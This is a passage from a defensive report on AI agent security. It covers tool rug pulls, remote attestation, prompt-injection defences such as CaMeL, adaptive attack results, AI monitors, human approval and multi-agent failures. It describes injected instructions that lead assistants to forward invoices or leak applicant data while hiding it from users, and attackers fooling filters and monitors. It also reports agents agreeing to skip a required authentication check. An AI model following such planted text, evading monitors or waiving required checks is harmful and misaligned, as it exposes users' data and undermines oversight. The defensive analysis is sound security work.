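A signature identifies a package's publisher and reveals later changes, but it doesn't show that the original package was safe. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) criticizes most harnesses for treating a signed and cleared skill as trusted. It proposes that a person should approve every irreversible action taken under an unverified skill. For a verified skill, a person would approve only actions outside the checked capabilities.

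Pinning works because the company has its own copy of the package. Suppose the office assistant's price-comparison tool instead runs on a supplier's server. The company reviews the tool on Monday, and on Tuesday the supplier changes the code so that every result includes a hidden instruction to buy from one shop. The company can't detect this by checking its own files, because none of them have changed. Anthropic told NIST that curation, meaning review by a trusted party, is the main defence today. Curation can reject suspicious suppliers, but an approved supplier can still change its code after the review.

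Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. Sometimes the tool's definition, which describes to the model what the tool does and what inputs it takes, changes too. The company's software could store a hash of the definition and ask for approval again if it changed. But *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to the Model Context Protocol, reports that current software doesn't alert users to such changes, and *ETDI* (2025) found that software typically doesn't recheck a tool's full definition after approval. Rechecking would still miss the supplier's change on Tuesday if the definition stayed the same.

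*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often tool servers change, covering all 21,643 servers in the protocol's public registry. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertised, and 370 had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show changes in what the tools do.

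Most of these changes were probably harmless. Many were rewritten descriptions, and Kraishan expects most of the 370 moves to be routine migrations. An automated scan of the code of 14,353 servers found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, though it could have missed disguised ones. But neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Kraishan recommends treating a new host as a change that needs fresh consent.

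Another approach is to test a remote tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) asks a tool fixed questions, records its answers and later repeats the questions. Over several weeks, seven tools drifted even though their servers' recorded version numbers stayed the same. In a simulated rug pull, checking the tools reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 per cent. However, the method refused only three of seven registry-side changes, and three of the four it accepted had just one recorded answer for comparison. A supplier who recognised the test questions could also presumably keep answering them correctly while changing the tool's other behaviour.

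### Remote attestation, step by step

If the company runs the assistant's harness in protected hardware, it can check what code started before giving it access to anything. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe the IETF's standard architecture, which has three roles. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the result. Here the attester is the protected environment that runs the harness. The company's key service can act as both verifier and relying party, because it holds the credential for the shop. The process has four steps:

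1. **Measure the code.** As the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of what it loads. If c is the harness code and s is its settings, the measurement is m = H(c, s).
2. **Sign the measurement with a fresh challenge.** The key service sends a random number, n. The processor signs m and n together with a key that software can't extract.
3. **Compare it with an expected value.** The key service checks the signature and confirms that n is the number it just sent. It then compares m with the hash of the approved harness, which the company computed earlier from a trusted copy.
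4. **Release a credential.** If everything matches, the key service issues a short-lived credential for the shop.

Without the challenge, an intruder could record the evidence, modify the harness, and then send the recorded evidence again. The credential also has to reach the right program, so the protected environment can create a key pair and include the public key in the signed evidence. The key service can then encrypt the credential so that only that environment can decrypt it.

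If someone changed the harness to copy every order to an outside address, its hash would no longer match and the key service would not release the credential. The harness might still run, but it couldn't buy anything without the credential.

Intel, AMD and Arm have technologies that protect a whole virtual machine this way. AWS offers a similar service, Nitro Enclaves, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses for an OpenClaw agent on Telegram. The agent can show a user a document, signed by AWS, that contains measurements of its code. In this version, the signed data leave out the user's message, so the document doesn't establish which question the agent was answering.

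Many organisations may find a lighter check easier to adopt. SPIRE, the main implementation of the SPIFFE identity standard, runs a small program on each computer. Before issuing an identity to a process, this program checks properties such as the process's user account and the hash of its container image. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that Block, a payments company, uses SPIFFE with related standards in production. The check depends on the computer's own software, so an intruder with full control of the machine could probably defeat it.

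Whichever method the company chooses, ordinary software should control when checks happen. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents had a policy of authenticating each other. In one run they agreed to skip the check in one direction, apparently because the models treated the policy as negotiable. A key service avoids this problem if it is programmed to require evidence every time.

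### What happens after start-up

The measurement covers what the hardware loaded at startup. An office assistant may then run for weeks, and much of what determines its behaviour can change during that time.

| Change after start-up | Does the original measurement reveal it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the harness's files on disk | No, but a new measurement after a restart would | Restarting and attesting again on a schedule |
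| An administrator edits the standing instructions | No, and a new measurement would reveal it only if it covered the instructions | Including the instructions in the measurement |
| The assistant saves a false note in its memory | No | Reviewing stored memories |
| The assistant reads the stranger's email | No | Narrow permissions |
| The harness loads a new tool | No | Fixing the list of tools, or checking it on every call |
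| A supplier changes a remote tool | No | Testing the tool's answers, with the limits described above |

Attestation can cover the assistant's instructions fairly easily if they change rarely. The company can treat each edit as a new release, compute a new expected value and restart the assistant. If the harness fetches the instructions from a database while running, the measurement covers only the code that fetches them.

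Memory is harder to attest because it is supposed to change. Anthropic warns that an attacker can plant misleading content in a document, which the agent may save to memory during routine work and act on much later. If the measurement included memory, saving Priya's preference for brass lamps would change the hash, and the key service would refuse the assistant until someone approved the new value.

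*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) therefore treats tools and memory differently. It gives each agent a certificate containing a hash of its list of skills, and recomputes that hash while the agent is running. Access continues only if

H(current skills) = H(certified skills).

Adding or altering a skill changes the hash and blocks access, but new memories and preferences don't affect it. The list includes a hash of the source code for open-source tools, but only a hash of the public description, such as the name, version and accepted inputs, for closed tools. The supplier's change on Tuesday would therefore pass this check as well.

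A company can test what its attestation covers by changing a copy of the assistant. It could alter one line of the harness, edit the instructions, add a tool and insert a false memory, then record which changes cause the key service to refuse a credential, and how soon.

### Attesting an agent's skills

Kurtz and Krawiecka propose extending the start-up measurement to every tool and skill, an idea they call speculative. The agent would begin each session with a fixed set of tools, and the hardware would measure them along with the harness and the model. One signed report could then show the purchasing system that the assistant had the approved tools for searching mail, placing orders and editing the budget sheet, and no others.

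This would suit the lamp order, because the company knows in advance which tools the task needs, but it wouldn't suit an agent that looks for new skills as it works. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that nobody has yet deployed a solution for tools that an agent loads while it is running. A measured tool may also be only a small program that connects to a remote service, which the measurement doesn't cover.

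The attestation report's value depends on whoever approved the tools. If a reviewer signed a spreadsheet tool without noticing a serious bug, the attested session would include that bug. Two approved tools could also be dangerous together, such as one that reads client files and one that sends email. Kurtz and Krawiecka call this the composition problem and suggest assessing the risk of each combination separately. That would take some of the same judgement as deciding which permissions a task needs.

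### Protected hardware runs harmful code too

In their April 2026 survey of about 80 sources on agent identity, Otsuka and colleagues conclude that protected hardware will "faithfully execute whatever code it is given". If the approved harness has a feature that sends customer data to its developer, the hardware will protect that feature from tampering and sign an accurate measurement of the code that contains it.

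A hijacked agent also passes attestation, because its harness, model and credentials are still genuine when it follows the instructions in the stranger's email and forwards the invoices. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container but not the content.

The survey identifies five gaps, including the lack of any way to verify an agent's intent, and argues that more engineering alone won't close them. Verifying intent is a demanding standard for an identity system. An employee's badge lets a company control who enters and cancel access afterwards, even though it doesn't reveal the employee's intentions. The survey's more practical findings are probably more useful to a buyer. It considers authentication the most mature part of agent identity, while no production-ready standard can trace authority through a chain of several agents. It also cites a separate poll in which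 only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as independent identities, and 45.6 per cent ran them on shared keys.

Attestation also doesn't establish that an agent is unique, though it makes copying more expensive. A company could run hundreds of copies of the same approved agent on different machines, and each would produce a valid measurement. If a supplier counted agents' votes or reviews, the copies could distort the result.

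Kurtz and Krawiecka explain that for fixed, deterministic code, verifying what is running effectively verifies how it will behave. An agent isn't fixed and deterministic, but the software around it often is. The company could therefore attest the gateway that rejects orders above $100, as well as the assistant. A customer or auditor who checked the evidence would know that this particular gateway program was running. If they had also reviewed its code and rules, they would know which orders it would reject, whatever the model requested.

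### Verifying which model produced an output

The company may pay for a strong model that resists many prompt injections, but the provider could save money by answering some requests with a weaker one. The company can't check for this by sending the same request twice and comparing the answers, because one model can give different answers to identical inputs.

The provider could label its outputs with signed records. Otsuka and colleagues report that OpenAI did this for images from DALL·E 3, using C2PA, a standard for recording where digital content came from. Such a record makes the provider's statement harder to forge or alter, but the company relying on the statement still has to trust that it is true.

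Protected hardware could provide stronger evidence by measuring the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protection must cover them too. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a research design, the Trusted Agent Platform, that creates a protected channel between a virtual machine and a graphics processor. It also records a signed token for each action, which links the output to the software and inputs that produced it. A company using someone else's model would need the provider to run this system, and would need a trustworthy expected value to compare with the measured weights.

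SVIP (Secret-based Verifiable LLM Inference Protocol) takes its evidence from the computation itself. As a model produces text, it computes internal values called hidden states, which depend on its weights. SVIP converts these into a signal that an outsider can check. If a provider substituted a weaker model, the hidden states would differ, and the provider should have trouble producing the right signal. Otsuka and colleagues present SVIP as evidence that a particular model produced a particular output, but point out that it can't show whether someone had manipulated the model's reasoning. An output could therefore pass the check even if it was the order that the stranger wanted the model to write.

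Operators often claim more broadly that the deployed agent is the one they documented. Zhao would test this claim by comparing identifiers in the agent's run records with the approved versions of the model, the tool definitions and controls such as approval rules. An auditor can do this with ordinary logs, but if the agent's software writes the identifiers, a modified copy could record the approved ones. Hardware attestation would help verify the harness, and could help verify the model if the provider supported it.

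### How ready each claim is

| Test | Known agent | Approved tool | Protected hardware | Stated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working implementations exist | Yes | Yes for packages, but not for the code behind remote tools | Yes for the hardware, while systems designed for agents are mostly prototypes | Research systems |
| A standard or shared format exists | RFC 9421 is a standard, but its profile for agents is a draft | Yes for ordinary packages, but the tool registry doesn't record definitions | Yes for the general process, but not for what an agent's measurement should include | No settled method for verifying the computation |
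| In use in live systems | Yes, by few agents | Yes for ordinary software, but less established for skills | Yes for ordinary software, but uncommon for agents | Labels on some outputs, but the survey reports no live use of SVIP |
| Measured against adaptive attackers | Forging a signature requires the key, but each website has to test its replay protection | *ProbeID* tested simulated changes, not suppliers trying to evade it | The hardware needs its own security testing, and a hijacked agent passes by design | The survey gives no such results |

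Websites can already use signed requests to verify that traffic came through a named service, provided they know which parts of a request each signature covers. Signed requests can't keep out unsigned agents that imitate people.

Companies can also deploy package signing with pinned versions now, and can prefer tools that they can install and pin. For remote tools, they can at least pin the host and the definition, and ask for approval when either changes. Detecting changes in a remote tool's code is still early-stage.

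Remote attestation can be deployed now to check which code started in a protected environment. Kurtz and Krawiecka place it late in their roadmap, after a company has listed its agents, assigned an owner to each and replaced long-lived keys. This order makes sense because a key service can't identify the approved assistant unless someone has recorded which version the company approved. Kurtz and Krawiecka would start with the riskiest agents, such as those that handle sensitive data or work across several organisations. Attesting an agent's full set of tools and instructions as they change is still early-stage.

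Verifying that an output came from a stated model is also early-stage, at least for a company that buys access to another company's model. For now, the buyer has to rely largely on its contract with the provider and on the model names in its logs.

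## Early-stage defences: injection resistance, monitoring, human approval and multi-agent oversight

A hijacked assistant can pass attestation, and narrow permissions only limit the damage it does. Companies also want to prevent the hijacking, or at least notice it in time. Vendors already sell products that they say can do this, but the evidence for them is much weaker than for scoped credentials or sandboxes.

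### Training and filtering against prompt injection

Developers can train a model to resist injection by showing it many emails, web pages and files that contain planted instructions, and rewarding it for continuing the user's task. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions prevail when a system prompt conflicts with text from users or third parties.

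Changing the prompt takes fewer resources. The harness can mark outside text with special symbols (spotlighting) or repeat the user's request after it (sandwiching).

A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that scores text and blocks it if it looks like an attack. Anthropic told NIST that it uses classifiers on the model's inputs, outputs and internal activations, in addition to training and permission dialogues.

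All these defences depend on a model recognising an attack. That is hard when the planted text looks like routine office business, such as a note about a new company policy. A stricter filter would catch more planted notes but also block more real ones.

### The source of the 90 per cent figure

The two think tanks claim that adaptive attacks get past defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't name the study behind this claim, but it is probably *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). In it, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report attack success rates above 90 per cent against most of the 12 defences they tested. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have no obvious interest in making such defences look weak.

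In their original evaluations, most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks for each defence. A program proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the more promising versions and tried again. Some attacks used reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm to improve the text, and others used gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input affect the model). The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

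| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, and 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks for changed behaviour | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON failed in 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

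A fixed test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2 per cent of the time on a standard benchmark, but 96 per cent of the time once the researchers adapted them to the defence. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search for attacks succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

The 90 per cent figure mostly reflects what an attacker can find after a long search, with plenty of computing power and, for the filters, feedback on how suspicious each version looked. It doesn't mean that nine out of ten malicious emails will work. RPO and Circuit Breakers also mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get around the developer's limits. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences kept untrusted text away from the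 model that chooses the actions.

### Results for models in 2026

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe a public competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with several AI developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. Across 41 scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. For example, an attack might make an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

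Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

These rates may overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. They may also understate it, because the attackers had only one turn to hijack the agent, and any attempt they didn't submit for judging counted as a failure. Of the 67,634 attempts they did submit, 12.8 per cent succeeded.

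Results for newer models vary widely with the test:

- VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, never succeeded in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards.
- TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94 to 3.77 per cent for hidden instructions against the three GPT-5.6 models in August. When the attacker posed as the user instead, the rate for one of those models, Sol, was about 0.05 per cent.
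- Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

Resistance seems to be improving, but the tests differ too much for a ranking. The models also change faster than the published comparisons. Anthropic released newer versions in November, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times to keep up, most recently in August. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company is also running a three-week bug bounty against the harnesses that real products use.

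### How a 1 per cent success rate grows

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the defence would need to limit the success rate per attempt to about 0.01 per cent.

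Real attempts aren't independent, as measurements from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* show:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per attempt, if independent | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 4.7% per attempt, if independent | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, measured against strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

The measured risk grew more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because attacks nearly always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface still reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1 per cent with them.

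A company can make repeated attempts harder by limiting how many messages from unknown senders its assistant reads. It should also ask vendors how many attempts their figures are based on, since results for the same model can differ greatly between one attempt and 100.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach assumes that planted instructions will sometimes fool a model, and keeps the model that reads them from choosing what to do. Willison proposed a version with two models in 2023. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops the idea further. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL combines the two models with older methods for tracking where information came from. For the lamp order, it would work roughly like this:

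1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds Priya's message, extracts the name of the lamp, orders it and updates the budget sheet.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns only a value, such as the lamp's name.
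4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against the company's policies.

Even if the second model reads the stranger's instruction to forward the invoices, the program has no step that forwards anything, because the planning model never saw the email.

The stranger might still change a value. If the second model returned the wrong lamp, the program would order it. A policy could stop some of these attacks, for example by refusing any delivery address that came from an email. But someone has to write that policy, and a policy that refused product names from emails would block Priya's request too.

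Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured CaMeL's protection and its drawbacks. They adapted an existing benchmark so that several agents shared each task, and ran 949 tasks containing injections on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent of the time with CaMeL in every agent.

Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Claude Fable 5 fell only from 1.5 per cent to zero, and for GPT-5.5 it was zero even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. The case for CaMeL therefore depends more on how it works than on these percentages. A model writes the program without reading the email, so an attacker can't add a step to the program by rewording the email.

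However, agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. On a separate set of 112 multi-step jobs, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it can't change the plan when a search turns up something unexpected. It also needs a description of what each tool returns, and the researchers had to add these descriptions. A request such as "Do whatever Priya's email asks" doesn't fit the design, because the steps are in the untrusted text.

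The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for agents that used ordinary tools. The system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a standard benchmark.

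It also had a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which an attacker influences which of the planned branches the agent takes. For example, many plans include a step to close a website's cookie notice, so an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it. The attacker chooses where the click goes without adding an action to the plan. A policy does little to prevent this because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tested extra checks, such as asking another model to confirm what is on the screen, but expect any such defence to work only some of the time.

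*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper suggests a simpler language designed for security.

### Anomaly detection and AI monitors

If an attack gets through, monitoring might detect it. Anomaly detection compares an agent's activity with a record of its normal activity and raises an alert when they differ. If the office assistant usually sends ten emails a day, mostly to colleagues, 200 emails to a new address would stand out, but one email with the month's invoices might not.

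Mallah suggests watching for attempts to exceed an agent's permissions, unusual messages between agents, sudden increases in the number of agents and heavy use of computing power. The Foundation for American Innovation wants monitoring to cover agents that have valid credentials but drift from their authorised purpose. It proposes that NIST explore ways to measure this drift and consider "risk budgets" that limit an agent's total exposure over a long task. For example, each email to an outsider might use one point, and the agent would have to stop after 20 points.

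False alarms are a serious problem for monitoring because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 25,000 actions a day, and five of them are part of an attack. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the attack actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise 4 correct alerts and about 250 false ones. Staff would have to check more than 60 alerts for each correct one.

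This makes it hard to decide what a monitor should be allowed to do. Mallah argues that monitors of riskier agents need the authority to shut them down, because the agents act faster than people can respond. That is reasonable for a payment system under attack, but a company that stopped work at every alert in this example would stop needlessly about 250 times a day. It could reserve automatic shutdown for a few clear signs, such as an attempt to use a forbidden credential, and send all other alerts to a person.

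An AI monitor is a model that reads another agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and judges whether they fit the task. It can use context that a statistical rule lacks. For example, it could flag an agent for forwarding invoices when its task is to order a lamp, even if the agent sends a normal number of emails.

However, the monitor may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. If it reads the stranger's email to understand what the agent was doing, the hidden instruction can affect it too. It may also repeat the agent's mistakes if it runs on the same model. Mallah adds that an agent able to deceive human evaluators could in principle deceive an AI evaluator. He cites research in which supervision broke down predictably as the supervised model became more capable than its monitor.

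The results for filters partly support this argument. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could fool a model and its filter at the same time, and that combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Those filters were small classifiers, though, and a capable monitor with access to the whole task may do better. Published tests have examined whether models recognise consequential actions and whether monitors catch the ones the models miss. In March, Anthropic summed up the results as showing "meaningful but incomplete coverage".

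A company could reduce the shared weakness by using a different model as the monitor and showing it only the user's request and the proposed tool calls. The monitor would then be harder to hijack, but it would have less context and might have trouble telling whether an unfamiliar recipient was a new supplier or the stranger. Detailed monitoring also exposes users' private data, and the Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring of agents as an open research problem.

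### Human approval

In many products, the harness already pauses before certain actions, asks a person for approval and continues only if they agree. Ordinary software can enforce the pause reliably, but the protection depends on the person noticing when something is wrong.

Like NIST, Anthropic warns that users may start approving requests by reflex, which it calls "consent fatigue". The Frontier Model Forum says that some forms of approval may create an illusion of oversight. These are plausible warnings from companies that see how people use agents, but they don't establish how often a tired user approves something harmful.

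Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* is more informative about users' habits. Experienced users of its coding agent let it run without approvals about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more. They seem to have moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. That can work well for code, which a user can usually correct, but an email may already have been sent by the time the user steps in.

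On the most complex tasks, the agent also asked for clarification on 16.4 per cent of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest ones. As tasks got harder, its questions increased faster than people's interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model partly recognises its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments. Such questions could have helped the user who wanted to delete only one person's recent emails. They are less likely to help against prompt injection, because an agent that mistakes the stranger's instruction for its user's may not be uncertain.

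Asking for approval less often should help people pay attention. If the office assistant makes 250 tool calls a day and each approval takes ten seconds, its user spends about 42 minutes a day approving them. If the harness asked only about the irreversible calls, which came to about two a day in the earlier estimate, the user could spend a minute on each and still save about 40 minutes a day. But the company would need a reliable way to identify the irreversible calls, and some reversible ones can also be serious.

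The approval request also has to show what the agent will actually do. Dziemian and colleagues chose their scenarios partly because users tend to read only an agent's final message, which a hijacked agent can make look normal. An approval screen should therefore take the recipient, attachment and amount directly from the tool call. If it shows the model's summary instead, an attacker may influence what the user sees.

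People can also approve a plan before the work starts. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent first examines the files without changing them, asks questions and presents a plan. Anthropic argues that this directs the user's attention where it is most useful, as long as the plan is short enough to read. The agent can still depart from an approved plan unless software enforces it. CaMeL's programs come closer to an enforced plan, since the interpreter can take only the steps they contain.

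A company can measure how well its approvals work by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that staff ought to refuse, such as an email to a made-up address, and counting how many people approve it. If most do, the company shouldn't rely on that approval step to stop a real attack.

### When several agents work together

Approvals become even harder to manage when agents share the work. The Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical for people to review every output when many agents run at once and influence one another.

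One simple control is to limit how many agents an agent can create. Mallah argues that exceeding the limit should require a person's approval at the time. The limit should apply to the whole task, because a limit on each agent still allows rapid growth. If every agent may create three others, one agent can lead to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents after four rounds without any of them breaking the rule. Mallah also wants service providers to limit how quickly agents can create new agents and identities.

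Limits on numbers don't stop a failure from spreading. Anthropic describes several ways this can happen:

- A compromised agent passes an attacker's text to the agent that assigned it a task. The second agent may trust this text more than it would trust a web page.
- A compromised agent persuades others to accept a false claim, and their agreement makes the claim look well supported.
- Agents share files, so a planted instruction can reach an agent that had no contact with the original source.

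Agents that run on the same model can also fail together without communicating. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to 500 office assistants and it works on one, it may well work on many of the others. A company that assessed the risk of each assistant separately would underestimate how much it could lose in a single attack.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A coordinating agent could request information from a database agent and send messages through a notification agent. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

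The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their original plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step to send the email. Each agent followed its own rules, but together they sent the applicants' data to an outsider.

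Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that this weakness is general. Their result covers any system in which one agent can call another, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and agents can use the result of one call in the next, an ability that is the main reason for using agents. In every such system, some user request will let the untrusted data influence an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure alone. The proof doesn't show that such requests are common.

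Multi-CaMeL divides every message between agents into instructions and data, and the receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. With multi-CaMeL, none of the attacks in the benchmark succeeded on any of the five models. Compared with protecting each agent separately, it lowered the job success rate across the 112 jobs by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

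Multi-CaMeL prevents one kind of joint failure, in which untrusted text becomes an instruction. It wouldn't prevent ten assistants from each ordering toner, because no attacker is involved and every order is valid. Mallah argues that a monitor assigned to one agent can't detect such behaviour, however good it is, because the problem appears only when the agents' actions are viewed together. A company therefore needs some monitoring across all its agents. This is fairly easy for totals such as spending or emails sent, but not for coordination that nobody has anticipated.

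Anthropic points out that using several agents can also improve security, because one agent can read untrusted content without having permission to act on it.

### Applying the four tests

| Defence | Working implementations exist | A standard or shared format exists | In use in live systems | Measured against adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and filters | Yes | No standard way to compare products | Yes | Yes, and persistent attackers often succeed |
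| Separating instructions from data | Research systems | No settled format | The published results come from benchmarks | Mainly fixed attacks, but rewording an email can't add a step to the plan |
| Anomaly detection and AI monitors | Yes | Wallsten and Oh Lam report that standards are underdeveloped | Yes, though filers call monitoring immature | Filters did badly, and monitors have incomplete coverage |
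| Human approval | Yes | No agreed list of actions that need it | Yes | There is evidence about users' habits, but little about attacks they catch |
| Limits on creating agents | Yes | No | In some deployments, according to Mallah | The limit is deterministic, but each installation needs testing |
| Detecting joint behaviour | Research only | No | No validated method to use | No |

Training and filters can be deployed now to reduce successful attacks, especially crude ones. They are still early-stage as protection against a persistent attacker, so a company shouldn't give an agent more access just because its model scored well on a benchmark.

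Separating instructions from data has the strongest argument behind it, but products that do this are still early-stage. It is most promising for repetitive work with well-documented tools, where a model can write the plan in advance. Agents that have to explore or use a screen currently lose much more of their usefulness with this defence.

AI monitors and anomaly detection are still early-stage as ways to prevent harm, though their alerts can help staff investigate. Companies can already require human approval before a few serious actions, but its ability to catch attacks is unproven. They can also limit the number of agents and their combined spending, but nobody has yet shown how to detect harmful coordination that those limits don't cover.

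## Why available controls are missing from many deployments

Many agents run without controls that their operators could install today. In March, Mallah told NIST that permission scoping and audit logging are "conceptually mature" but "severely underimplemented" in current agents. According to the filing, agent frameworks commonly collect broad credentials that last indefinitely, and nothing revokes them automatically when an agent starts behaving strangely. Mallah also wrote that most consumer products lack tamper-evident logs that users can read, and called this "an implementation gap, not a technical barrier".

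Mallah didn't say how common either problem is. Other researchers have measured parts of both, and their evidence is better for permissions than for logs.

### Excess access in tools and ordinary software

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) catalogued 21,097 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 4,806 they triaged, 787 (16.4 per cent) could access the computer's file system although their function had nothing to do with files. Some of the 787 may only read a settings file, and the access alone doesn't show that any of them misused it. But the researchers' reports to developers led to 13 security advisories, two of which concerned a server from Anthropic, which created the protocol.

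*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a related flaw, in which some servers reuse a user's authorisation without checking which program is calling. If the office assistant has logged in to a purchasing server, another agent on the same computer might be able to place orders through it. The flaw is widespread and appears in mature projects as well as new ones, so inexperience probably isn't the main cause. The researchers analysed public code and ran local tests, which can't show how many companies are exposed.

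Ordinary software is also often given more access than it needs, and the habit seems to have carried over to agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. These workflows are automated jobs, such as building and testing a program. They mostly repeat the same steps, so their owners could have worked out the necessary permissions in advance.

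### How well agents' actions can be reconstructed

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a "bill of materials" for agents, a structured file that lists what an agent can access, remember and change, and what records it keeps. Its results, reported in June, cover 13 open-source agents, including coding agents such as Aider, document-retrieval agents such as PrivateGPT, and multi-agent systems such as AutoGen.

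Each agent received an auditability score out of 100, which combined six things:

- what the agent logs
- whether the log resists tampering
- how long the log is kept
- whether anyone controls changes to the agent's prompts
- whether the file includes hashes of the tool descriptions
- whether the file records where its information came from

Coding agents had the highest average, at 34.6, and retrieval agents the lowest, at 21.0. Dutta and Moharir conclude that many current agents don't keep enough evidence to reconstruct an incident reliably.

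The scores are based on what the files declare, and Dutta and Moharir didn't run the agents to check, so a score of 34.6 doesn't mean that an agent records about a third of its actions. An undocumented logging feature would count as missing, and a documented feature that drops entries would count in full. The scores also describe the agent software before a company installs it. If a company added a mail gateway and a separate log service, its installation would be much easier to audit than the score suggests. With only 13 agents in three groups, one unusual agent could also shift an average considerably.

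The low scores are still consistent with the audit by Dai and colleagues, who found that none of 16 agent frameworks had a record outsiders could check.

### What developers disclose

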